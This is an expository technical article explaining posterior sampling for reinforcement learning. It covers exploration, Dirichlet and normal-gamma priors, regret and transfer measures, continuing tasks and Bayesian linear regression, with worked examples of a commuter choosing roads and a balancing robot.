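# Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning: how it explores, and how its prior shapes learning in new tasks

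## Exploration in reinforcement learning and how learning is measured

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward from an environment whose rules it is not given. Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning (PSRL) is one method for deciding what to try. The agent keeps a probability distribution over the environments it might be in, draws one at random, acts for a while as if that were the real environment, and then updates the distribution based on what happened. The starting distribution, called the prior, may assume very little or may include knowledge from earlier tasks. This choice can affect how well the agent performs at first, how fast it improves, and how well it performs in the end.

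### A commuter and a bridge

The usual model of an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, the probabilities of each next state given the current state and action, and rewards. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) illustrates learning with a commuter who does not know how long each road takes. A smaller version of the example has two roads, a highway and a lane that leads to an old bridge. The commuter has driven the highway for years and knows that it gets her to work on time on 60% of mornings. She has never tried the lane. If the bridge is open, she has a 90% chance of being on time, and if it is closed, she will be late. The states are her possible locations, the actions are the roads, and the reward is 1 for arriving on time and 0 otherwise. The only unknown is *p*, the probability that the bridge is open.

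One morning's drive is an episode, a single run of the task from its start state. The horizon *H* is the number of steps in an episode, here 2. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) uses *S* for the number of states in an MDP, *A* for the number of actions and *K* for the number of episodes, so the agent takes *T = HK* steps in total. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state (and, with a fixed horizon, at each step). Its value function is the expected total reward from each state to the end of the episode. At an open bridge the value is 0.9. At home, the policy "take the highway" has value 0.6 and the policy "take the lane" has value 0.9*p*, so the lane is better if *p* is above 2/3.

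The commuter's prior is her probability distribution over possible MDPs before she has any observations, which here is a distribution over *p*. Her posterior is that distribution updated on her observations using Bayes' rule. If she starts with every value of *p* between 0 and 1 equally likely, the mean is 1/2. Finding the bridge open on her first observation would raise the mean to 2/3, and finding it closed would lower it to 1/3. Vlassis, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, list among the benefits of this approach that a prior can encode knowledge of the domain and so speed up learning. For example, if a neighbour told her that the bridge is nearly always open, she could include that in her prior and learn faster.

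Regret is the reward an agent loses, summed over episodes, compared with always following the best policy:

$$\text{Regret} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left[ V^{*}(s_0) - V^{\pi_k}(s_0) \right]$$

where $s_0$ is the start state, $V^{*}$ is the value of the best policy and $\pi_k$ is the policy the agent follows in episode *k*. If the bridge is in truth open on 80% of mornings, the lane is worth 0.72. Each morning on the highway then costs 0.12, and 200 such mornings cost 24 punctual arrivals.

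A commuter who always takes the road with the best current estimate will incur the full loss. Under the uniform prior, the lane's expected value is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, less than the highway's 0.6, so she never tries it and her estimate never changes. This is the conflict between exploiting and exploring. Taking the highway is the best choice for today, but trying the lane would lower today's expected reward by only 0.15, and what she learns could gain her many times that much on later trips.

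### Four ways to explore

The simplest remedy is to act at random occasionally. An ε-greedy agent takes the action that looks best with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise picks any action with equal probability. It will eventually try the lane, but its random choices ignore what it has learned about which actions are worth exploring. In an example from Russo and colleagues, one action has succeeded in 600 of 1,000 trials, a second in 400 of 1,000, and a third in 2 of 5. The third action may well be the best and the second almost certainly is not, yet ε-greedy is equally likely to pick either when it acts at random. The problem is far worse in tasks with many steps. Belomestny and colleagues describe a chain of *S* states in which the agent can step left or right and finds a reward only at the far end. Until it has found the reward once, it has no reason to prefer either direction, so it has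 to step right every time by chance. The expected wait grows in proportion to 2 to the power *S*, and exceeds half a million episodes for a chain of 20 states.

An optimistic agent explores deliberately rather than by luck, acting as if uncertain actions were as good as the data allow. The standard example is UCRL2, which Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010) introduced in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*. It works out which MDPs are statistically plausible given the observations so far and selects the one with the highest achievable average reward. It follows a near-optimal policy for that MDP until it has doubled the number of times it has used some action in some state, then recalculates. An optimistic commuter with no data on the bridge would assume that it is always open and take the lane on the first morning. The commuter would keep taking the lane unless closures lowered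 the most favourable plausible value of *p* enough to make the highway look better. It is hard to decide which MDPs should count as plausible. Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, object that UCRL2 sets its limits separately for each state and action. The optimistic MDP can therefore err in the favourable direction everywhere at once, which is very unlikely, and the set of plausible MDPs may be much too wide.

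Bayes-optimal exploration follows the policy that maximises expected total reward under the prior, taking into account how every possible observation would change later choices. It gives up reward for information only when that information is expected to make up the loss later. For the commuter with the uniform prior, this policy can be calculated by hand, working backwards from the last morning. She should try the lane first if she has at least eight mornings left, and never take it if she has seven or fewer. The calculation is short because the numbers of open and closed bridges she has met summarise everything she has learned. In general, as Sokolova, Sokolov and Polson explain in *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026), the tree of possible future data grows exponentially, and it can be reduced to a table of manageable size only when a few numbers summarise the data. They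 consider trials with two or three treatments and several hundred patients tractable. An MDP is much harder. Even with five states and two actions, there are 50 kinds of transition to count, and the table needs an entry for every combination of counts that could arise.

Posterior sampling uses the probability distribution without the look-ahead. At the start of each episode, the agent draws one MDP from the posterior and follows the policy that is best for it. On the first morning, the commuter draws a value of *p* between 0 and 1 and takes the lane if the draw is above 2/3, which happens one time in three. If she finds the bridge open, her chance of taking the lane the next morning rises to 5/9. If she finds it closed, the chance drops to 1/9. Each of these chances equals her posterior probability that the lane is the better road, which is why some authors call the method probability matching.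 In the three-action example of Russo and colleagues, posterior sampling picks the actions with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18, so nearly all the exploration goes to the one other action that might still turn out best.

Posterior sampling does not account for how much time is left. On her last morning before retirement, the commuter may still try the lane, although she can no longer use what she finds out. Osband and colleagues state that PSRL is neither Bayes-optimal nor a direct approximation of Bayes-optimal behaviour. Its appeal is that the agent has to solve only one ordinary planning problem per episode.

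### From two treatments to Markov decision processes

Posterior sampling is older than reinforcement learning. W. R. Thompson proposed it in 1933 for choosing between two medical treatments with unknown success rates. Sokolova and colleagues give the formula for his rule, which computes the probability that treatment 2 is better, given the results so far, and assigns the next patient to treatment 2 with that probability. Under uniform priors, one success with treatment 2 and one failure with treatment 1 raise this probability from 1/2 to 5/6. Thompson's motive was ethical, since a trial that splits its patients equally keeps giving half of them the worse treatment. He hoped for "a considerable saving of individuals otherwise sacrificed to the inferior treatment".

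For decades hardly anyone followed this up, though several researchers hit on the same idea independently. *A Bayesian Framework for Reinforcement Learning* (Strens, 2000) extended the idea to MDPs. Strens regarded the Bayes-optimal solution as intractable and proposed that the agent instead draw a single hypothesis about the whole MDP and, in a new step, keep it for an entire trial. This helps in the chain problem above. An agent that draws a new hypothesis at every step may turn round halfway along, whereas one that keeps a hypothesis under which the far end is valuable continues to the end and finds out whether it is. Strens argued that the method converges to the best policy, but gave no limit on how much reward the agent loses on the way.

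Meanwhile, interest revived in a simpler setting, the multi-armed bandit problem. Named after slot machines, it has one state and episodes of one step, as in Thompson's trial. Two empirical studies showed how well Thompson's rule performed on such problems, which drew theorists' interest. *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (Agrawal and Goyal, 2011) then gave the first proof that the rule's expected regret grows only logarithmically with time. For MDPs, the method remained mainly a heuristic until 2013, when Osband and colleagues proved the first bound on its regret, averaged over the prior.

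### Performance at the start, on the way and at the end

Regret summarizes a whole history of learning in one number. Researchers who study transfer, the use of knowledge from earlier tasks in a new one, usually want more detail. *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Taylor and Stone, 2009) lists several measures, all of which compare an agent that has earlier knowledge with one that has none. Jumpstart is the gain in performance at the start of the new task. Time to threshold measures learning speed as the amount of experience the agent needs to reach a set level of performance. Asymptotic performance is the level at which performance settles after long training. Total reward is the area under the learning curve, the graph of performance against experience.

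These measures can disagree. For example, two hypothetical agents might learn a task in which the best policy earns 100 per episode. One has a prior from earlier tasks that helps at first but wrongly rules out the best policies. The other starts without any knowledge from earlier tasks.

| Reward per episode | Episodes 1–100 | 101–200 | 201–300 | From 301 on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with earlier knowledge | 60 | 70 | 80 | 85 |
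| Agent without it | 10 | 40 | 75 | 95 |

The informed agent has a jumpstart of 50 and reaches a threshold of 80 sooner, by 100 episodes. It never reaches a threshold of 90, which the uninformed agent reaches at episode 301. The uninformed agent also has the better asymptotic performance, at 95 against 85. Which agent has the higher total reward depends on how many episodes are counted. After 1,000 episodes the informed agent is ahead, with a regret of 19,500 against 21,000. The two are level at episode 1,150, and after 2,000 episodes the informed agent is behind, with a regret of 34,500 against 26,000.

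Learning curves cross in experiments too. Strens tested posterior sampling in a simulated maze where the agent collects flags on its way to a goal, and compared it with a rule of thumb that favours the least-tried action. In the first phase of 20,000 steps, the agent collected 1,508 units of reward with the rule of thumb and only 750 with posterior sampling. In the second phase the scores were 1,800 and 1,763. By the eighth phase posterior sampling was slightly ahead, with 1,864 against 1,856. Strens reports that this late lead is statistically significant, but it is small. Which method collects more reward in total depends on how long the agent runs, because at 8 units per phase posterior sampling would need about a hundred phases to make up its deficit from the first two.

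Taylor and Stone recommend reporting several measures, because a method may beat another on some and lose on others. Each measure has limits. Jumpstart describes performance before any learning in the new task. Asymptotic performance may take prohibitively long to observe, and it can be hard to tell whether an agent has really stopped improving. The choice of threshold is partly arbitrary, as the difference between 80 and 90 in the table shows, and total reward suits tasks with a definite duration. When a prior comes from earlier tasks, it also matters whether the time spent on those tasks is counted. Most of the methods in their survey leave it out. That is reasonable if the earlier experience exists anyway, but it makes a method look better than it is if someone had to gather that experience for the purpose.

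Regret is the best policy's expected total reward minus the agent's, so for a given task and a fixed number of episodes, it ranks agents exactly as expected total reward does. On a graph, it is the area between the learning curve and a horizontal line at the best policy's level. A jumpstart reduces this area at the left edge, and faster learning reduces it in the middle. A shortfall in asymptotic performance adds area on the right for as long as the agent runs; for the informed agent in the table, it adds 15 per episode. Total regret does not show how much each of these contributes. An agent that earns 80.5 in every episode and never learns also has a regret of 19,500 after 1,000 episodes. The growth of regret is more informative. If regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, that rules out a permanent shortfall, though the first hundred episodes may still have been terrible.

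## How the algorithm works in problems with finitely many states

If a task has finitely many states and actions, the agent can store its whole posterior as a table of counts and a few numbers about rewards. In *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* (Osband and Van Roy, 2016), the algorithm takes only two inputs, a prior over MDPs and the episode length *H*. The agent knows which states and actions exist, but it has to learn the transition probabilities and usually the rewards.

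### One round of the loop

In each episode *k*, the agent does four things:

1. It draws one MDP, $M_k$, from the posterior. The draw contains transition probabilities and a mean reward for every pair of state and action, including pairs the agent has never tried.
2. It works out the best policy for $M_k$, treating the draw as the truth.
3. It follows that policy for all *H* steps.
4. It updates the posterior on the transitions and rewards it observed.

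Planning uses backward induction, which starts at the end of the episode, where no reward remains, and works towards the beginning. Set $V_{H+1}(s) = 0$ for every state. Then, for $h = H, H-1, \dots, 1$, calculate

$$Q_h(s,a) = \bar r_k(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P_k(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{h+1}(s'), \qquad V_h(s) = \max_a Q_h(s,a)$$

where $\bar r_k$ and $P_k$ are the mean rewards and transition probabilities in the draw. $Q_h(s,a)$ is the expected reward from step *h* to the end if the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and acts as well as possible afterwards. The policy picks the action with the largest $Q_h$ in each state. It can depend on the step as well as the state, because an agent with two steps left may do best to take a small reward nearby that it should pass over with twenty steps left.

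The plan is optimal for the drawn MDP but may be poor in the real one. If the draw makes an action look better than it is, the agent tends to take that action and collect observations that correct the mistake. When an action looks worse than it is, the agent may avoid it for the whole episode and learn nothing about it, but a later draw can lead the agent to try it. The posterior narrows only where the agent keeps collecting data, and the agent never tries an action that is inferior in every MDP its prior allows. The tutorial *Posterior Sampling for RL* therefore goes too far when it says this process is certain to concentrate the posterior around the true model.

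### Why each policy comes up as often as it is likely to be best

PSRL extends probability matching, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines for single actions in a bandit problem, to whole policies. Given the agent's history, the posterior describes its uncertainty about the true MDP, $M^*$. The sampled MDP, $M_k$, comes from that same posterior. The two therefore have the same distribution, and so does anything calculated from them in the same way, including the best policy. If $\pi^*(M)$ is the best policy for *M*, with a fixed rule for ties, then for any policy π

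$$\Pr(\pi_k = \pi \mid \text{history}) = \Pr(\pi^*(M_k) = \pi \mid \text{history}) = \Pr(\pi^*(M^*) = \pi \mid \text{history})$$

The left side is the probability that the agent follows π, and the right side is the posterior probability that π is optimal. Both depend on the prior, so if the prior makes a policy wrongly unlikely to be optimal, the agent will seldom follow it until the data correct the error.

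The agent never calculates the probability that each policy is optimal. With 6 states, 2 actions and a horizon of 20, there are 2<sup>120</sup> deterministic policies, more than 10<sup>36</sup>. Instead, the agent draws one MDP and solves it, which Russo and colleagues point out is equivalent to keeping a posterior over optimal policies and drawing a policy from it.

### Why the agent keeps its draw for a whole episode

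An example from Russo and colleagues shows how much it can matter to keep one draw for an entire trial, as Strens proposed. The agent starts in the middle of a chain with *N* states on either side. It knows how its moves work and that exactly one end has a reward, with left and right equally likely. An episode is just long enough to reach one end.

An agent that draws once per episode might draw an MDP with the reward on the left. It then walks left *N* times and finds out whether the draw was correct. Either way, it knows where the reward is after one episode. An agent that redraws at every step is equally likely to go left or right each time, so it wanders around the middle. For *N* = 10, the chance that all ten steps go the same way is 1 in 512, and adding one state to each side halves it. The expected time to reach an end therefore grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

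Russo and colleagues use the term deep exploration for exploration that needs a consistent run of actions like this. They suggest treating each episode as one round of a bandit problem in which the actions are complete policies. Redrawing partway through an episode would then be like abandoning a bandit action before seeing its payoff. Their example is extreme because the only thing left to learn under its prior is which end has the reward. They also simulated the chain with a vague prior over all transitions and rewards. Redrawing at every step did less badly there, but still worse than drawing once per episode, and the gap grew with the length of the chain.

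Earlier work had suggested that an agent could do better by drawing several MDPs and planning optimistically across them. Osband and Van Roy (2017), in *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?*, tried this and found almost no difference from drawing one. They suspect that the earlier comparison used a faulty version of posterior sampling that redrew the MDP at every step.

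The drawback of keeping a draw for a whole episode is that the agent cannot change its plan in response to what it learns until the next episode. If it reaches the left end early in a long episode and finds nothing, it keeps following a plan that no longer makes sense.

### Priors that reduce learning to counting

To run the loop, the agent must update its posterior and sample from it. Conjugate priors make both easy because the posterior has the same mathematical form as the prior, so an update changes only a few numbers.

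For transitions, the standard choice is the Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to 1. Take one state and action, and let $p_i$ be the probability that the next state is *i*. The prior density is

$$f(p_1, \dots, p_S) \propto \prod_{i=1}^{S} p_i^{\alpha_i - 1}$$

The parameters $\alpha_i$ are pseudo-counts, which work like transitions the agent has already seen. If the agent then observes $N_i$ real transitions to each state *i*, the probability of these observations is proportional to the product of the terms $p_i^{N_i}$. Bayes' rule multiplies this by the prior, so the exponents add up and the posterior is a Dirichlet distribution with

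$$\alpha_i \leftarrow \alpha_i + N_i$$

To draw a set of probabilities, the agent takes one random number from a gamma distribution with shape $\alpha_i$ for each next state $i$ and divides each number by their total. Each $p_i$ has mean $m_i = \alpha_i / \alpha_0$, where $\alpha_0$ is the sum of all the pseudo-counts, and variance $m_i(1 - m_i)/(\alpha_0 + 1)$. As observations accumulate, $\alpha_0$ grows and the draws cluster more tightly around the mean, so the agent explores less without needing a separate rule for when to stop.

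The Beta distribution is the Dirichlet distribution for two outcomes. The commuter's uniform prior over *p* was a Beta(1,1), and finding the bridge open once would update it to a Beta(2,1).

A Beta prior also suits rewards that are either 0 or 1. *Tightening Exploration in Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* (2020) extends it to rewards anywhere between 0 and 1 by counting each reward as a fraction of a success and the remainder as a fraction of a failure. For example, rewards of 0.3 and 0.8 turn Beta(1,1) into Beta(2.1, 1.9), with a mean of 0.525. This method treats rewards as if they were always 0 or 1, which is the largest variance that rewards in this range can have for a given mean. If the real rewards vary little, the posterior stays wider than necessary.

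The usual prior for rewards with a bell-shaped distribution is the normal-gamma. It covers two unknowns, the mean reward and the precision τ, which is 1 divided by the variance. The prior has four parameters: a guess $\mu_0$ at the mean, a pseudo-count $\lambda_0$ for that guess, and the shape $c_0$ and rate $d_0$ of a gamma distribution for τ. After *n* rewards $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with average $\bar x$, the parameters become

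$$\mu_n = \frac{\lambda_0 \mu_0 + n \bar x}{\lambda_0 + n}, \qquad \lambda_n = \lambda_0 + n, \qquad c_n = c_0 + \frac{n}{2}$$

$$d_n = d_0 + \frac{1}{2} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - \bar x)^2 + \frac{\lambda_0\, n\, (\bar x - \mu_0)^2}{2(\lambda_0 + n)}$$

The new mean is an average of the prior guess and the observed rewards, weighted by how many observations each is worth. The last term of $d_n$ adds to the estimated variance when the average observed reward differs from the prior guess. If all four parameters start at 1 and the agent receives rewards of 0.2 and 0.4, then $\mu_n$ = 0.53, $\lambda_n$ = 3, $c_n$ = 2 and $d_n$ = 1.17. Of the 0.17 increase in $d_n$, only 0.01 comes from the difference between the two rewards, and the rest comes from the distance between their average, 0.3, and the prior guess of 1. To draw a mean reward for planning, the agent draws τ from the gamma distribution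 and then draws the mean from a normal distribution with mean $\mu_n$ and variance $1/(\lambda_n \tau)$.

*Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?* uses a simpler version that fixes the precision at 1 and learns only the mean. The appropriate prior depends on the rewards, so *Reinforcement Learning for Markovian Bandits* (2021) implements both the Beta and the normal-gamma. PSRL does not require a conjugate prior. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Initial Pure Exploration* (2017) notes that the agent can instead draw from the posterior with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that approximate a distribution by a long random walk. This is slower, and the draws are only approximate.

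### The same three trips under two priors

Suppose the commuter's lane can lead to three situations at the river: the bridge is open, there is a queue, or the bridge is closed. She can then press on or turn back. Pressing on gets her to work on time with probability 0.9 if the bridge is open, 0.5 if there is a queue and 0 if it is closed. Turning back gets her there on time with probability 0.3 whatever the situation, and the probability for the highway is still 0.6. She knows these probabilities but not how often each situation occurs. In three trips, she has found the bridge open twice and a queue once, so her counts are (2, 1, 0).

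Backward induction starts at the river. She should press on if the bridge is open (value 0.9) or there is a queue (0.5), and turn back if it is closed (0.3). At home, the value of taking the lane is therefore 0.9$p_1$ + 0.5$p_2$ + 0.3$p_3$. The table compares a prior equivalent to 3 imagined trips with one equivalent to 30.

| Prior | Posterior | Mean probabilities | Mean value of the lane | Chance that PSRL takes the lane |
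|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet(1, 1, 1) | Dirichlet(3, 2, 1) | 0.50, 0.33, 0.17 | 0.67 | 76% |
| Dirichlet(10, 10, 10) | Dirichlet(12, 11, 10) | 0.36, 0.33, 0.30 | 0.58 | 36% |

The two priors differ only in strength. Both have a mean of one third for each situation, and she has made the same three trips in both cases. If she planned with the mean probabilities, she would take the lane the next morning under the first prior and the highway under the second. With PSRL, she sometimes takes the lane and sometimes the highway under either prior.

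Two draws from the first posterior, Dirichlet(3, 2, 1), might look like this:

| | Open | Queue | Closed | Value of the lane | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday's draw | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.73 | Lane |
| Tuesday's draw | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.55 | Highway |

If she takes the lane on Monday and finds the bridge closed, her counts become (2, 1, 1). The mean value of the lane falls from 0.67 to 0.61 under the weak prior, but only from 0.585 to 0.576 under the strong one. The strong prior would be an advantage if she had good reason to believe it, but otherwise she will need many more trips to overcome it.

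### What the usual "uninformative" priors assume

Researchers who want PSRL to start with little knowledge still have to choose numbers, and each choice assumes something about the task. The most common pseudo-count is 1 for every possible next state, which *Evolving Robustness--Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) recommends when there is no prior knowledge to draw on. All lists of transition probabilities are then equally likely. Osband and colleagues used 1/*S* instead, as did Xu, Dong and Van Roy (2022), in *Posterior Sampling for Continuing Environments*. In a task with 100 states, the two choices are very different:

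| | Pseudo-count 1 | Pseudo-count 1/*S* |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined transitions for each state and action | 100 | 1 |
| Estimated probability of a next state after seeing it once in one try | 0.02 | 0.505 |
| The same after 100 times in 100 tries | 0.505 | 0.99 |

With a pseudo-count of 1, the agent expects the outcomes of an untried action to be spread across the whole state space, and a hundred identical outcomes shift that expectation only halfway. With 1/*S*, it expects the action to lead to one of a few states, and it quickly learns which ones. The smaller pseudo-count suits tasks in which actions have fairly predictable results, as in most mazes and games, while the larger one makes more sense if outcomes are spread widely. The difference grows with the number of states, so results from a six-state task provide little evidence about which choice is better in a large one.

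The second assumption is independence. In *Bayesian learning of the optimal action-value function in a Markov decision process* (2025), for example, the prior on transitions is a product of separate Dirichlet distributions, one for each state and action, so what the agent learns about one pair does not change its beliefs about any other. A robot that slips on one icy tile will be just as confident on the next. Independence makes the update simple, but the agent must try every action in every state that might matter. PSRL does not require independence, and *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the algorithm for an arbitrary joint prior. In the two-ended chain, the prior links two states, so an agent that finds no reward on the left can infer that the reward is on the right.

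The prior on rewards can also encourage exploration directly. Osband and colleagues restrict rewards to the range from 0 to 1 in their theory but set the prior mean to 1 in their simulations, with a pseudo-count of 1. Xu and colleagues use the same values for RiverSwim, a six-state test task with a reward of 0.005 at one end and 1 at the other. An untried action therefore has an expected reward equal to the highest in the task. If an action yields 0.005 each time, the agent's estimate of its reward drops to about 0.50 after one try and is still about 0.10 after nine. While the estimate is falling, actions the agent has tried less often look more attractive.

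This prior mean makes the algorithm optimistic, which complicates the comparison with optimistic algorithms because some of the exploration in these simulations comes from the prior mean and not from the random draws. The 2017 experiments of Osband and Van Roy are a cleaner test because they use a prior mean of 0, but they do not remove the effect entirely. With a standard deviation of 1, about 16% of the draws for an untried action still exceed 1, and planning favors the actions that happen to have high draws.

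Osband and Van Roy tested how much these choices matter by varying the pseudo-counts and the assumed precision of rewards on a chain of ten states. PSRL worked well across several orders of magnitude. It performed poorly in some runs only when the assumed precision was very high, which makes the agent give too much weight to its first few rewards. These results are encouraging, but they come from one small task with the same kind of independent priors throughout.

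### What a round costs

Backward induction considers every next state for every state and action at each of *H* steps, so it takes about $HS^2A$ multiplications. For 100 states, 4 actions and a horizon of 20, that is 800,000, which an ordinary laptop can do in well under a second. Drawing the transitions takes $S^2A$ random numbers, or 40,000 in this example, and the update changes only the entries for the *H* transitions and rewards the agent has just observed. If each action can lead to only a few states and the prior leaves out the rest, all of this takes much less computation.

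Osband and Van Roy say that posterior sampling needs no more computation than solving a single known MDP. They argue that an optimistic algorithm that learned as much from the same data would probably be intractable. Drawing a new MDP at every step would also take a lot of computation, since the agent would have to plan *H* times per episode.

PSRL can use any planning method that suits the task. *Reinforcement Learning for Markovian Bandits* considers bandits in which each arm has its own changing state. Ten arms with four states each have over a million joint states, too many for a convenient table of transitions. The agent instead samples a model of each arm and calculates a Gittins index for each of the arm's four states, so it needs only 40 indices in total. These indices rank the arms by how worthwhile each is to play in its current state.

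### Tasks that never reset

Many tasks have no natural episodes. A heating controller, for example, never returns to a fixed start state. In such tasks the agent has to decide when to draw a new sample from the posterior, and its regret is measured against the best achievable average reward per step.

Some tasks of this kind are impossible to learn without losing a lot of reward. Osband and Van Roy (2016) describe an agent that makes one choice between two doors. One leads permanently to "heaven", where the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step, and the other to "hell", where it receives nothing. If each door is equally likely to lead to heaven, no algorithm can have an expected regret below half the number of steps. Proofs therefore assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes. They typically assume that it can get from any state to any other by following some policy, except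 for states that it eventually leaves for good whatever it does.

The simplest solution is to impose artificial episodes, such as one day for a power plant. This works if the designer knows roughly how far ahead the agent must plan. If the episodes are too short, the agent may never learn the best policy, and if they are too long, it wastes time on outdated plans. The agent can also lose some reward each time it changes plans and moves to a different part of the task, and with episodes of fixed length, these losses never become rarer.

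Osband and colleagues therefore used UCRL2's doubling rule to decide when the agent redraws. The agent redraws often at first, when each observation changes the posterior a lot, and rarely later. *Thompson Sampling for Learning Parameterized Markov Decision Processes* (Gopalan and Mannor, 2014) allows a more general sequence of redrawing times, which can include each return to a particular state if the agent is sure to keep returning.

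The doubling rule creates a problem for the proofs. At the start of an episode, the drawn MDP and the true one have the same average reward in expectation, but this need not hold over the whole episode if its length depends on what happens. Osband and Van Roy demonstrate this with a task that has one state and one action, where the reward is either always 1 or always 0, with equal probability. The agent redraws as soon as it receives a reward, and otherwise after 1,000 steps. If the true reward is 1, the first episode ends after one step. If it is 0, the episode lasts 1,000 steps, and half the time the reward in the drawn MDP is 1 throughout. On average, the total reward over the first episode is therefore about 250 units higher in the drawn MDP than in the true one. An earlier proof for a rule of this kind had assumed this difference was zero, so its argument fails, though its result may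 still be true.

In *Learning Unknown Markov Decision Processes*, Ouyang, Nayyar and colleagues (2017) repaired the argument by adding a second condition. Their algorithm, Thompson Sampling with Dynamic Episodes (TSDE), redraws when the visits to some state and action have more than doubled, or when the episode has become one step longer than the previous one. The agent therefore knows the maximum length of an episode before it makes the draw, which the proof requires. In *T* steps, TSDE redraws at most $\sqrt{2SAT \log T}$ times. With 6 states, 2 actions and 100,000 steps, that is at most 5,256 plans, or about one every 19 steps. Over ten million steps, it is at most about one every 160. The plans can be approximate, as long as the error in the *k*th plan is no larger than 1/(*k* + 1).

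Early on, TSDE gives the agent little time to follow any one plan. The first episode lasts at most two steps. An episode also ends when the number of visits to any combination of state and action more than doubles from its value at the start of the episode, as it does on a first visit. An agent crossing unfamiliar territory will therefore draw a new model from the posterior at almost every step, which fails in the two-ended chain.

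Xu and colleagues replace these conditions with chance. In their algorithm, Continuing PSRL, the agent redraws at each step with probability 1 − γ, where γ is a number slightly below 1. If γ is 0.99, it keeps each draw for 100 steps on average. When it plans, it uses γ as a discount factor, so that a reward *h* steps away counts for $\gamma^h$ of its value:

$$V(s) = \max_a \Big[ \bar r_k(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P_k(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \Big]$$

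The agent will still be following the same draw *h* steps later with probability $\gamma^h$, so a policy's discounted value equals the total reward the agent can expect from it before the next redraw. The redrawing times also do not depend on what the agent observes, which avoids the problem with the doubling rule.

There is no last step to work backwards from, so the agent solves this equation by starting with any values and repeatedly applying the right-hand side. Belomestny and colleagues prove for a fixed policy that each pass shrinks the largest error by at least a factor of γ, and the same holds when the agent takes the best action. With γ = 0.99, about 230 passes reduce the error to a tenth of its initial size, and the computation per pass is proportional to $S^2A$. An agent with a larger γ therefore needs more computation for each plan, although it plans less often.

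If γ stays fixed, the agent always plans over a limited period and may never reach the best long-run average reward. Xu and colleagues therefore raise γ for longer runs, so that the average time between redraws is $\sqrt{T/(SA)}$. In the example with 100,000 steps, the agent would keep each draw for about 91 steps and make about 1,100 plans. If the agent does not know how long it will run, it can assume the run will end at the next power of two and raise γ each time it passes one.

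Continuing PSRL performed about as well as TSDE in Xu and colleagues' simulation of RiverSwim. Its main advantage is in larger tasks, where counting visits is impractical. An agent that sees camera images may never encounter exactly the same state twice, so its visit counts may never double. Redrawing at random times needs no counts, and Xu and colleagues also used it with a neural network in place of the table.

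## Priors for continuous states and actions

Visit counts also fail when states are physical quantities, such as the angle of a robot's arm measured to several decimal places. With separate pseudo-counts for every state, the robot could not apply what it learned at 30.12 degrees to 30.13 degrees, and its posterior for the current state would nearly always equal its prior. The designer could divide each quantity into intervals and count visits to the resulting cells, but an arm with three joints has three angles and three speeds, so ten intervals for each make a million cells. A grid is also a crude prior, since it treats all states within a cell as identical and neighbouring cells as unrelated.

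The prior therefore has to specify how experience with one state and action bears on others. In *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension*, Osband and Van Roy proved that PSRL's regret then depends on the complexity of the family of possible models instead of the number of states. One measure of this complexity, the eluder dimension, is roughly the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which no output can be predicted from the earlier ones. If the outputs at different inputs are unrelated, it equals the number of possible inputs. For a linear model with *p* input variables and *n* outputs, it grows only like *np*, apart from a logarithmic factor. A linear model of the arm, with six state variables and three motors, would have 9 × 6 = 54 weights.

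### Bayesian linear regression

Take one coordinate *y* of the next state, and let *x* be the list of numbers that describe the current state and action. A linear model assumes $y = x^\top \theta + \varepsilon$, where θ is a list of unknown weights and ε is Gaussian noise with known variance σ². The conjugate prior for the weights is a Gaussian with mean $\bar\theta$ and variance λ for each weight. If the rows of a matrix *X* hold the inputs so far and the vector *y* holds the outputs, the posterior is also Gaussian. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give its mean and covariance:

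$$\mathbb{E}[\theta \mid \text{data}] = \left(\frac{X^\top X}{\sigma^2} + \frac{I}{\lambda}\right)^{-1}\left(\frac{X^\top y}{\sigma^2} + \frac{\bar\theta}{\lambda}\right), \qquad \text{Cov}[\theta \mid \text{data}] = \left(\frac{X^\top X}{\sigma^2} + \frac{I}{\lambda}\right)^{-1}$$

The agent only has to keep two running totals, $X^\top X$ and $X^\top y$, and 1/λ acts as a pseudo-count. Unlike a count, the data term depends on where the observations lie. Large inputs give more information about the weights than small ones, and inputs that all point in one direction give no information about the weights in other directions.

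For example, suppose a robot balances on two wheels. Its tilt *x*, in degrees, is multiplied by an unknown factor *a* at each step, and its motor adds a correction *u*, so the next tilt is *ax* + *u* plus noise with variance 1. The true value of *a* is 1.2, so without correction the robot falls over. After each of three steps, the robot subtracts its own correction from the new tilt, which leaves *y* = *ax* plus noise:

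| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt *x* | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Next tilt minus correction, *y* | 1.5 | 1.9 | −0.7 |

The squares of *x* sum to 6, and so do the products *xy*, so the estimate from the data alone is 1. With a prior mean of 0, the posterior mean is 6/(6 + 1/λ) and the posterior variance is 1/(6 + 1/λ).

| Prior standard deviation | 1/λ | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation |
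|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.96 | 0.40 |

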